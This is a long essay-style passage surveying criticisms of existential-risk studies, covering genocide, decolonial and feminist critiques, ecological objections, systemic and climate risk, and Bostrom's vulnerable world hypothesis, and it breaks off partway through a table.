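Bostrom claimed that few people study the end of all humanity. Comparing the number of papers on human extinction with the number on genocide does not test that claim, because a history of the Rwandan genocide is about something else. Schuster and Woods make a stronger point when they cite the large literatures on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered weapons, since a physicist can spend a career on nuclear war without writing the words "human extinction". Their counts also make the field's neglect of genocide harder to excuse, because its researchers could learn from thousands of papers how people come to destroy one another.

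### Survivors and rescuers

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, asked whose world people expect to end. They examined popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse, and concluded that it is motivated by a desire to secure "white futures" rather than by a general concern for the future. They contrasted this writing with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

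One of their targets was the American economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited. Hanson suggested that underground refuges might save humanity from extinction. A hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so he raised the idea of filling a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and their usual tools. They would need the discipline to stay inside until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave living people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate.

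Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he had meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He wrote that he did not much care about their race, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. He is right that his proposal does not involve holding anyone captive. It does not mention pay or consent either, but most readers assume both when someone suggests recruiting people for a job.

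His reply does not answer a narrower criticism. The plan treats the foragers, like their tools, as supplies for somebody else's project, whose success is judged by a return to farming and then to industry. Hanson does not consider in the passage whether the survivors would want that. Whyte finds a related habit among sympathetic scholars and campaigners, who cast themselves as the heroes who will save Indigenous peoples from colonial violence and the climate crisis.

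Feminist writers have asked who the hero of such stories usually is. Joanna Zylinska's *The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* (2018) identifies him as "Man", who imagines himself as self-sufficient and separate from nature, and who expects to repair the world with the same confidence that damaged it. The book finds him both in stories of planetary doom and in the remedies that technologists propose, such as settling other planets or upgrading the human body. Zylinska would prefer to abandon this idea of the human. She starts from people's vulnerability and their dependence on one another and on other living things, and asks how to live well in that condition instead of escaping from it.

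Kerry Mackereth made a similar point in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of The Good Robot, the feminist technology podcast she hosts with Eleanor Drage. She said the field pictures humanity as an undifferentiated mass, yet keeps an individual at its centre who is "often male, often white". She also complained that people still do not see the famines of the British Empire as an existential risk to those who starved.

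Schuster recalled a lecture in which a well-known existential-risk scholar discussed making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster said that most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he had not heard the speaker mention asking for their consent.

Schuster and Woods develop the feminist argument in another chapter of their book, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. They follow Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who started from the experience of living in a body that others judge by its sex or race. On this basis they criticise a suggestion by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu that men in particular should undergo "moral bioenhancement", biological changes meant to improve their behaviour. Schuster and Woods find it ironic that this suggestion reflects a masculine taste for quick technical fixes, and they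 prefer the slower work of changing relations between the sexes without coercion. They admit that care does not guarantee safety, and quote María Puig de la Bellacasa's remark that it can also oppress.

The same chapter discusses a harsher criticism by the theorist Claire Colebrook. She argues that Bostrom's real aim is to preserve an ability, intelligence, so that its loss would count as extinction and the loss of a people "merely" as genocide. Bostrom would indeed not regard the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by an intelligent successor as a catastrophe in itself, but his definition does not imply that more intelligent people matter more than others.

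A rescuer's identity also does not determine whether a rescue would work. A white economist might design a refuge that saved everyone's descendants. The criticism is stronger against plans that need other people's land or labour, because anyone who thinks only about humanity as a whole can easily forget to ask the people concerned.

The critics disagree about what should replace these stories. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among writers who think apocalyptic politics is dangerous, and points to other theorists who have tried to reclaim it. Chipato and Chandler also doubt the hopeful alternatives, warning that decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future can slip back into modern ways of governing and disciplining people.

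### Whether the category decides the priority

Leaving genocide out of a category does not necessarily mean considering it unimportant. An epidemiologist can leave car crashes out of a study of infectious disease without thinking them trivial, and Bostrom called the disasters below his threshold tragic. But he attached a rule for action, maxipok, to his category, and anyone who follows it will spend money on stopping a genocide only to the extent that this makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

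A defender of the field can answer that an extra researcher does most good where few others are working. Schuster and Woods's own figures support this defence, since Scopus held about 70 papers on genocide for every one on human extinction. But the number of papers is a poor measure of how well people are protected from being killed, since governments still fail to prevent genocide despite thousands of studies of it. *Endgame Philosophy* gives no figures on funding, so it remains plausible but unproven that Bostrom's definition drew money away from genocide prevention.

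Much of the field has moved away from Bostrom's threshold. Schuster and Woods acknowledge that most of its scholars prefer the broader category of global catastrophic risk. Woods told The Good Robot that many of them now do practical risk analysis for policymakers, though he thinks Bostrom's original model still dominates popular lectures and magazine articles. The broader category only partly resolves the objection, because it still requires worldwide loss and so excludes the destruction of one small nation.

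By 2023 a few researchers in the field saw existential risk as inseparable from a wider class of threats to individuals, communities and particular "worlds", citing Mitchell and Chaudhury. Outside the field, Stümer, Dunn and Eisler (2024) edited a collection on the end of worlds that includes Paolo Vignolo's chapter on the conquest of the Americas under the heading "World Ending Experiences".

One way to make this wider view precise is to say for whom a risk is existential. On this usage, the European conquest was an existential catastrophe for the nations it destroyed but not for humanity. Longtermists could still hold, with Parfit, that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone, but they would have to argue for that directly, because "existential" would apply to both losses.

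## Ecological objections and the charge of human-centredness, from 2017

If a catastrophe can be existential for one people but not for humanity, it can also be existential for tigers, or for most species on Earth. Ecological critics say that the field leaves out such losses, and they usually call this human-centredness. The term covers three charges: that the field values other species only for their usefulness to people, that it values intelligence rather than life, and that it underestimates the danger that collapsing ecosystems pose to people. The charges need different evidence, and even an ecologist who cared only about human beings could make the third.

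The ecological objections concern the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The phrase excludes nearly all living things, so the loss of a beetle or the collapse of a rainforest counts only if it affects intelligent life. Bostrom made clear that the intelligent life that survives need not be human.

If humanity's successors lived happily as computer programs on a planet with no forests, fish or birds, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived. If a virus killed every person but harmed no other species, whales would multiply and forests would grow back over the cities, but this would count as an existential catastrophe, at least if no other intelligent species evolved.

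### Other species as means

Audra Mitchell, who later co-wrote the attack on "white futures", works in International Relations (IR), the academic study of world politics. Mitchell's *Is IR going extinct?* (2017) starts from evidence that the Earth may be entering a sixth mass extinction, which could threaten most existing forms of life. IR scholars care a great deal about survival and security but have no framework for mass extinction. Mitchell argues that they make a category mistake by treating extinction as an extreme form of death. For example, the death of the last passenger pigeon in an Ohio zoo in 1914 was the death of one bird, but it also meant that no passenger pigeon could ever live again.

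Parfit similarly argued that the number of deaths is not the worst thing about a war that kills everyone. Anyone who accepts his reasoning about people has to explain why it does not apply to pigeons. The usual explanation is that the human future could contain far more value, but this assumes a view about who counts morally.

Mitchell had already co-written *Planet Politics* (2016), a manifesto with Burke, Fishel and colleagues that extended the slogan "we are all in this together" to animals, ecologies and the biosphere. *Stretching concepts at the cowshed* (2026) continues the theme in the discipline by calling for a "multispecies politics". Mitchell's premises support the complaint that scholars have neglected other species, but they do not establish that writers on existential risk value those species only as means, which depends on what those writers say.

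In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sets aside "new dark ages for humanity or the natural world (terrible though they would be)" because his subject is the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He therefore does not treat the ruin of nature as existential in its own right. But he denies that only humans count. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, so if they disappear, nobody will be left who can deliberately do what is best for animals or anything else.

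Ord's argument answers the charge of human-centredness by making human survival partly a means to the good of other species. A defender can add that the Sun is slowly brightening and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that only a technological species could do anything about it. But most species last a few million years at best, so today's tigers would benefit only if humans protected them now. Ord's argument also assumes that people will use their power more kindly than they have so far. *How should IR deal with the end of the world* objects to the ideal of stewardship itself, arguing that worrying about it feeds human hubris. That may be true of some stewards, but no other species will be able to deflect an asteroid.

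Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, then colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have argued from inside the field for valuing nonhumans for their own sake. In a 2021 paper they surveyed work on the ethics of artificial intelligence and found that it gave nonhumans little and inconsistent attention. They deliberately took no position on which nonhumans deserve moral consideration or how to weigh their interests against human interests.

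### Intelligence or life

The complaint that the field prizes intelligence is almost the reverse of the charge of human-centredness, because it implies that the field cares too little whether human beings survive. Cremer and Kemp note that the techno-utopian approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value rather than by human extinction. Avoiding existential risk in that sense would not guarantee that people, or living nature, survive as they are.

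According to *The ethics of species extinctions*, a review of the philosophical literature, breeding programmes and synthetic biology used in conservation can alter a threatened species so much that it is unclear whether the resulting animals still belong to it, and philosophers must also ask whether that matters morally. Bostrom answered that it need not matter in the case of *Homo sapiens*. A conservationist who considers it a loss to replace tigers with improved tigers could consistently object to replacing people with improved people.

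Bostrom does not value intelligence alone, however. He classed a brilliant civilisation of unconscious machines as a failure. Many utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century have also counted the well-being of animals, and Peter Singer is best known for defending them. It would be unfair to accuse these utilitarians of valuing animals only for their usefulness to humans.

But the vast numbers in Bostrom's calculations can make animals irrelevant. Entomologists often estimate that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time. Over a billion years, that makes 10²⁸ years of insect life, compared with Bostrom's 10¹⁸ years of human life if people stay on Earth. Suppose that insects can feel, which nobody knows, and that a year of an insect's life matters a millionth as much as a year of a person's. The insects then count for ten thousand times as much as the people. But if Bostrom's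 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life come about, the simulated people count for 10³² times as much as the insects. A total utilitarian should therefore think about insects a great deal if they expect humanity to remain on Earth, but can almost ignore them if they expect it to fill the universe with computers.

Bostrom's definition also leaves some room for nature. It depends on a standard of value, so someone who treasures wild nature could class the dead planet of happy computer programs as a flawed realisation, though the definition itself gives no reason to do so.

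### Ecosystem collapse as a danger to people

The field paid some attention to ecosystems. In 2016 the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk invited Peter Kareiva, a conservation scientist, to speak at its conference on avoiding species extinction. The talk led to a paper with Valerie Carranza, his colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) assessed which of the "planetary boundaries" could bring down civilisation if crossed. Johan Rockström and others had proposed these boundaries in 2009 as the limits of a safe space for humanity.

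| Boundary | Could crossing it be existential? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Warming causes further warming, and the harm comes late |
| Fresh water | Yes | Shortages bring disease and conflict, and climate change worsens them |
| Ocean acidification | Yes | It threatens seafood and the reefs that shelter coasts from storms |
| Biodiversity loss | Unlikely | No clear way for it to end civilisation |
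| Nitrogen and phosphorus | Unlikely | The damage is serious but local |
| Conversion of land to farming | Unlikely | No clear mechanism apart from the loss of species |
| Chemicals and airborne particles | Unlikely | People see the harm quickly and act |
| Ozone depletion | No longer a concern | An international treaty is reversing it |

Kareiva, a conservation scientist, and Carranza call extinctions "ethical and spiritual losses, but perhaps not an existential risk". They argue that although the world might lose as many as half its species, the number in any one place often stays about the same because species from elsewhere replace those that vanish. They add that the experiments linking fewer species to poorer ecosystems are small and show effects such as lower plant growth. They accept that losing 90 per cent of species could be apocalyptic but say that nobody predicts it.

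This verdict is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Kareiva and Carranza conclude that the greatest danger is ignorance of how ecosystems work, because governments cannot prepare for unknown threats. If so, the lack of a known mechanism is weak evidence that losing half of all species would be safe. They also advise societies to preserve variety because it makes complex systems more resilient, and they complain that diets and cultures are becoming uniform. But they observe that ecosystems also become more uniform when newcomers replace local species.

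Their case for the three dangerous boundaries also has gaps. They write that close to 20 per cent of the world's protein comes from the oceans, but the 2016 UN Food and Agriculture Organization report they cite put fish, including freshwater fish, at about 17 per cent of *animal* protein and under 7 per cent of all protein. More importantly, they call a risk existential if it could end "civilization as we know it", even in one region. Their historical examples include the Irish potato famine and the fall of the Anasazi pueblo culture after a twelfth-century drought. Neither comes close to an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. To establish a risk of that kind, they would have to show how regional disasters become a worldwide collapse and why nobody would recover.

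Extinction would be even harder to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. An online essay, *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, argues that even the loss of 99 per cent of species would be more like a farming disaster, and that some worse catastrophe would have to cause such a loss. According to *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future*, the total mass of land vegetation has halved since farming began about 11,000 years ago. Over the same period, the human population grew from a few million to more than eight billion. People have so far flourished while depleting the rest of nature, though that does not prove they can continue to do so.

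It is easier to defend the milder claim that failing ecosystems could weaken societies and make other disasters more dangerous, which makes ecosystem failure a risk factor in Ord's sense. But this claim gives little reason to protect most species, since losing a rare orchid or a cave-dwelling fish would barely affect civilisation. Anyone who wants to save such species needs to argue that they matter for their own sake.

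### Would the rest of nature be better off?

Todd May, an American philosopher who wrote for the general public rather than for the field, questioned whether people should want humanity to survive at all. The argument of May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, has four premises:

1. Humans destroy habitats and cause animals immense suffering, through climate change, population growth and factory farming.
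2. They are unlikely to stop.
3. Their extinction would still be a real loss, because no other animal makes art, pursues science or wonders at the world as people do.
4. The suffering outweighs that loss.

May tentatively concludes that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He defends the last premise by asking how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. He reasons that human culture cannot justify what humans do to animals unless animals matter vastly less than people. May does not propose that anyone now alive should die, since that would cause great suffering, whereas people who are never born lose nothing.

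A total utilitarian would reject that last step. The Shakespeare example also compares animal suffering only with the loss of culture and leaves out ordinary human happiness, which would be lost too. May's later book on the subject, *Should We Go Extinct?*, includes happiness among the good things that humans bring to the world, according to Daily Philosophy's review, *Better for Us if You Leave Now*.

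Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) attacked the second premise by asking why humans should not simply stop destroying the world. May partly concedes this in his book. According to Kirkus Reviews, he recommends a smaller population and an end to factory farming and rainforest clearance, and thinks the world might be better off without us if these changes are not made. In an essay for Literary Hub, he compares humanity to someone who has done something terrible and will keep doing it for as long as they live. The comparison works only if reform fails, and closing the factory farms would remove one of the worst harms on his list without anybody giving up having children.

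### Wild animals against species

May counts the harm that humans do to animals, but judging human extinction also requires estimating how animals would fare without people. Most farm animals would disappear, and wild ones would multiply. He grants that nature is cruel, but holds that no other species' predation is nearly as deep or widespread as the harm humans do. But predation is only part of the problem. If a pair of fish produces 2,000 young and the population stays level, about 1,998 of them die before they breed, many within days. If those young can suffer, and if most such lives contain more pain than pleasure, then more wildlife could mean more suffering.

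Few ecologists would welcome the conclusions that some writers have drawn from the suffering of animals. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought it plausible, though uncertain, that the average wild animal's life is worse than no life at all. If so, the spread of humanity has been good for wild animals, because it has left fewer of them. The essay *When has the world ever been net positive* asks whether, given animal suffering, letting extinction happen might be the least harmful course. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp treats the value of the planet's continued existence as an open question, given how much suffering there is on it.

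The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Meat Eaters*, distinguishes the value of a species from the good of its members. If people sterilised every animal of a species and the animals lived longer as a result, the species would die out without harm to any of them. He also asks why animals should have a special value as a group just because they can breed with one another, which would give that value to donkeys but not to mules. The suffering of prey seems to him much more certain than the value of species. He therefore sees a reason to welcome the disappearance of predators, provided it did not cause an ecological upheaval more harmful than the predators had been.

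Conservationists put species ahead of individual animals. New Zealand has set out to wipe out its rats, stoats and possums by 2050 to save native birds, which means killing millions of animals that can feel pain. The programme divides two views that are both less human-centred than Bostrom's. Someone who values species will see it as a rescue, while someone who values individual animals will want to know how the rats die and whether the birds' lives are good enough to justify the killing.

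They would also amend his definition differently. "Earth-originating sentient life" would include the rats but not the forests. "Earth-originating life" would include both, but hardly anything would then count as extinction, because bacteria deep in the Earth's crust would survive almost any disaster.

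## Separate hazards or connected systems, from 2018

Kareiva and Carranza assessed the planetary boundaries one at a time. Most writers on existential risk do the same with asteroids, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, asking whether each could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. From 2018, several researchers, many of them inside the field, objected that this approach overlooks how smaller problems could combine. Their objection concerns causes rather than values, so a total utilitarian who cares only about the far future could accept it.

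### How disaster researchers break down a risk

Disaster researchers distinguish a *hazard*, the event or process that threatens harm, such as an earthquake, from the risk it poses. The risk also depends on *exposure*, which is how many people or things lie in the hazard's path, and *vulnerability*, which is how badly they would be harmed. Suppose 100,000 people live on a fault with a 10 per cent chance of a strong earthquake in the next decade, which would kill 5 per cent of them because their houses are weak. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 100,000 × 0.05, or 500. Nobody can make the earthquake less likely, but strengthening the houses so that half as many people die would halve the risk.

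Cremer and Kemp note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adds a fourth element, *response*, because measures taken against a danger can themselves do harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, dozens of frail patients died in the hurried evacuation of nearby hospitals and nursing homes.

The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the older three-part scheme to human extinction and permanent collapse. They wrote existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In their view, one enormous hazard would be enough to end civilisation but is not necessary, since a minor shock could bring down a society that had already become fragile. They call such slow, undramatic endings "boring apocalypses", and cite historical studies in which small disturbances toppled weakened civilisations. They also sort vulnerabilities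 by how they come about:

| Type of vulnerability | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, here and now | People need constant supplies of food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | Governments invest little in food sources for a volcanic winter |
| Active | Existing arrangements create a weakness | The world relies on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | Somebody keeps the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

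A purely technical remedy may fail for the missiles because governments accept some danger of accidental war to keep their threats credible. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. They also fear that simple fixes give false comfort. A government that has paid for faster vaccine production, for instance, might neglect the public distrust that would keep people from taking the vaccine.

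They allow an exception for hazards so powerful that preparation is pointless, such as a physics experiment that made the region around the Earth uninhabitable. But their categories overlap badly. Artificial intelligence appears as a hazard, an intentional vulnerability and a form of exposure. Their formula has no units, so nobody can calculate anything with it, as one can for the houses on the fault. It is more useful as a checklist for finding protective measures other than removing the hazard.

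A second scheme, from the Cambridge centre, has a clearer practical use. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the human failure to prevent or contain it. For example, if nobody can deflect a large asteroid, its impact throws up dust that winds carry around the world, blocking sunlight and causing harvests to fail.

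Supervolcanoes and nuclear wars could also block out sunlight. A way of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, and an analyst who studied only asteroids would underrate it. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that addressing several risks is not enough to make a measure a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter. They left the human failures out of their tables because including them would split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak calls for different precautions from one that starts in poorly monitored farm animals.

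### Where a catastrophe becomes existential

Cremer and Kemp questioned the line between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones. Drawing it requires knowing which disasters humanity would eventually recover from, yet economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. They think Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors has the same fault. In their view, artificial intelligence counts as a direct risk largely because people can tell a story, though a far from complete one, in which it kills everyone. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

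They would ask instead how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. This question requires more knowledge than the old one, and someone who cannot say whether a famine would end civilisation cannot say how much it raises the odds of that either. But errors do less harm under the new question. An analyst who puts a danger at 0.5 per cent when it is really 1 per cent will still take it seriously, while one who classifies it as "not existential" may stop thinking about it.

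Cremer and Kemp illustrate the point with stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They do not think the technique directly poses a risk of global catastrophe. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

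Suppose greenhouse gases alone would warm the world by 3°C, and the spraying holds the rise to 1.5°C. A nuclear war then grounds the aircraft for years. Soot from burning cities might cool the planet at first, but most of the masked 1.5°C would return within a decade or two, several times as fast as the world is warming now. Farmers would have to cope with this change just after losing their fuel, fertiliser and trade. The war is the hazard here, and the spraying, a response to an earlier danger, has left the world vulnerable to any long interruption. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, call this *latent risk*, a danger that people create now but that becomes active only if conditions change.

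The example is less damaging to the field than it looks. Seth Baum and two colleagues had already described such a "double catastrophe" in 2013, so some of the field's researchers were studying interactions before their critics complained. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that a few powerful countries with spare equipment could keep the spraying going through all but the most extreme catastrophes. That makes a sudden stop less likely, but the exceptions are the catastrophes that the field's researchers are most interested in.

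### Climate change as the test case

The dispute over method matters most for climate change, which almost nobody expects to kill everyone directly. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could still lead to worldwide collapse or eventual extinction, and complained that scientists had hardly studied the worst cases.

Their argument starts from the "fat tail" of temperature forecasts, meaning that extreme warming is unlikely but not unlikely enough to ignore. *Climate Endgame* adds that damage probably rises faster than temperature. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of moderate warming that does one unit of damage, and a 10 per cent chance of extreme warming that does 20. Extreme warming then accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected damage.

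*Climate Endgame* also draws on history, noting that climate change played a role in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five great mass extinctions, and that carbon is now entering the air faster than at any time in the geological record. *Considering catastrophe*, a press release about the research, mentions simultaneous harvest failures in the main farming regions, new disease outbreaks, methane from thawing permafrost and the loss of cloud cover.

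This is good evidence that the worst cases deserve study, but it does not show how likely they are. The societies that collapsed were regional, and a changing climate was usually one cause among several. Unlike humans, most of the species that died out in the mass extinctions could not move crops or build shelters. A lack of research also does not make a disaster more likely. Kemp answered, in the Cambridge press release *Climate change* (2022), that ignoring the worst cases is "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst".

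John Halstead was much less alarmed in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), a report he wrote as research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that warming above 6°C had become less likely than people once thought. He expected world agriculture to survive even extreme warming, though with great harm to the poorest countries. He accepted that parts of the climate system might pass tipping points, but did not think the effects would cause human extinction.

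According to the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted the work. They may not have agreed with it, since Halstead thanked them in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, his announcement of the report, but described the views and mistakes as his own. As a review of known mechanisms, the report is strong evidence that heat and hunger alone will not wipe out humanity, but weaker evidence about wars or political breakdowns that a hotter climate might help to cause, because researchers have much less data on those.

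MacAskill drew on this research when he wrote that even 15°C of warming would not take most regions past the lethal limits for crops. Torres replied in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that today's best science does not support MacAskill's claims about extreme warming. Even if MacAskill is right about the lethal limits, crops can survive without yielding enough to feed the people who depend on them. Warming of 15°C is far beyond what climate scientists expect, though, so this dispute concerns only the least likely outcomes.

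Kemp and Halstead could both be largely right. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. Warming could contribute to a disaster on that scale without threatening humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Kemp and Halstead disagree more sharply about indirect effects, where small changes in assumptions can greatly change the conclusions.

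Ord's estimates show how large climate change's indirect effect could be. In *The Precipice* he put the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over the next century, and the total risk from all sources at one in six. If climate change made the other dangers 1 per cent more likely, it would add about one in 600, which is more than its direct share. If it were as serious a risk factor as Ord thinks great-power conflict is, it would add a tenth of the total, or one in 60, which is half the risk he assigns to engineered pandemics. Nobody has measured this indirect effect, so anyone who calls climate change a minor or major existential risk is relying on a guess about the effect's size.

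### Setting priorities

Ord's risk factors are also the field's most direct reply to the complaint, since they let an analyst count indirect harm while keeping a list of final dangers. If a drought leads to a war and the war to the release of an engineered virus, the virus is still what kills people. A defender can say that the list already covers the last step of every chain and that researchers need only adjust the probabilities. This works if they do adjust them, but someone who estimates the danger from viruses by looking only at laboratories will leave out the risk added by the drought.

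A second reply is that people must choose where to spend their money and time. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, guessed that climate change's indirect contribution was "something like 1 in 1,000", as quoted in *Climate change problem profile*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion. It judged nuclear war and pandemics each more than ten times as likely as climate change to cause extinction, and thought it more important to tackle them directly than to work on what makes them worse.

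If climate change raises the risk of a pandemic by a tenth, stopping climate change completely would remove only that increase, and better disease surveillance could probably reduce the risk as much for far less money. This case for targeting a danger directly is weaker when one cause contributes to many dangers, because the benefits of addressing the cause add up. Cutting emissions also prevents a great deal of ordinary harm, though that gives longtermists little reason to prioritize it.

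### Tightly connected systems and slow damage

Arnscheidt and colleagues, including Kemp, have since tried to explain why the world might be growing more fragile. They point to closer connections between countries, a loss of diversity in things such as crops, and a growing dependence on technology that no one person understands. Close links and a lack of variety can amplify a hazard, so that a small shock becomes a much larger disaster. In 2021, for example, a single container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost world trade billions of dollars.

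They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose a loose ladder has a 1 per cent chance of falling in a year, independently of the others. On average one falls every year, and the chance of losing all of them at once is effectively zero. If the tied ladders have a 0.1 per cent chance of falling together, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder a year, but losing them all becomes a real possibility. Tying the ladders therefore makes sense for someone who wants to minimise accidents, but not for someone whose main fear is losing everything. Global trade may pose the same choice, since it relieves local famines but also lets a failure spread.

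Arnscheidt and colleagues also consider what would follow a collapse. Survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the most accessible fossil fuels, although they could salvage metal from ruined cities. If there were too few of them to cooperate effectively, they might gradually die out. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction without making the whole Earth uninhabitable. This supports Cremer and Kemp's doubts about the line between catastrophe and extinction, but Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that any account of life after a collapse is speculative.

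The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful system suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse they can't reverse. Liu and colleagues had made the related point in 2018 that computer-aided surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but might also help a dictator hunt down opponents, or make nuclear war more likely by exposing weapons a rival had thought safely hidden.

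Slow damage gives people more time to notice and repair it than a sudden takeover would. It is therefore existential only if it also destroys their ability to respond, and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on that happening before they act.

Such accounts are hard to test, because almost any outcome fits the claim that everything interacts. Covid-19 spread along air routes and disrupted trade, as the systemic view predicts. It also killed about 15 million people in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate, without causing a worldwide collapse. This suggests that the connected world is sturdier than the critics fear, but nobody can run the test with a worse disease. Estimates for single hazards are no easier to check, since nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction this century was one in six.

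Narrower claims about amplification are easier to test. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that when food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually drives prices up further. Economists can check this against past price shocks. An agreement to keep exports moving would help whether the initial shock was a volcanic eruption, a war or a drought.

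## Securitization and emergency powers, from 2019

Measures against a disaster can themselves cause harm, as the hurried evacuation of hospitals near Fukushima did. A government could use fear of the end of humanity to justify almost anything. Critics have raised this concern since Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagined a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that the police can catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction.

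### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known theory of such justifications in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They used *securitization* to mean the process of persuading others that something threatens their survival, and they were more interested in this process than in how dangerous the thing is. Somebody with authority, usually a political leader or official, warns of a threat and names what is in danger (the *referent object*), often a state or a nation. The speaker has only attempted a securitization until an audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim. Acceptance lets the speaker break rules that normally apply, for instance by ruling by decree or detaining people without trial. Buzan and his colleagues generally saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred to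 return issues to normal debate.

In an American example, Cremer and Kemp argue that the threat of sudden nuclear war justified a "profoundly autocratic move", which gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". The speakers were Cold War presidents and military planners, who warned that Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour. The referent object was the United States, and the audience was Congress and the voters, who mostly accepted the move. As a result, a president can order a nuclear attack without a vote in Congress, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

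President Truman reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself in August 1945, just after the bombing of Nagasaki, when no other country had one. The arrangement began partly as a restraint on his generals, and the need for speed became its main justification later. No statute explicitly gives the president sole authority to order a launch, so the audience accepted the arrangement largely by not objecting, and securitization theory offers little guidance on whether silence counts as acceptance. Bostrom cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several ranks down the chain of command.

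### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

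His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
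3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

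| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause it | A technology that lets a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can strike back |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases warm it by 15 or 20°C |
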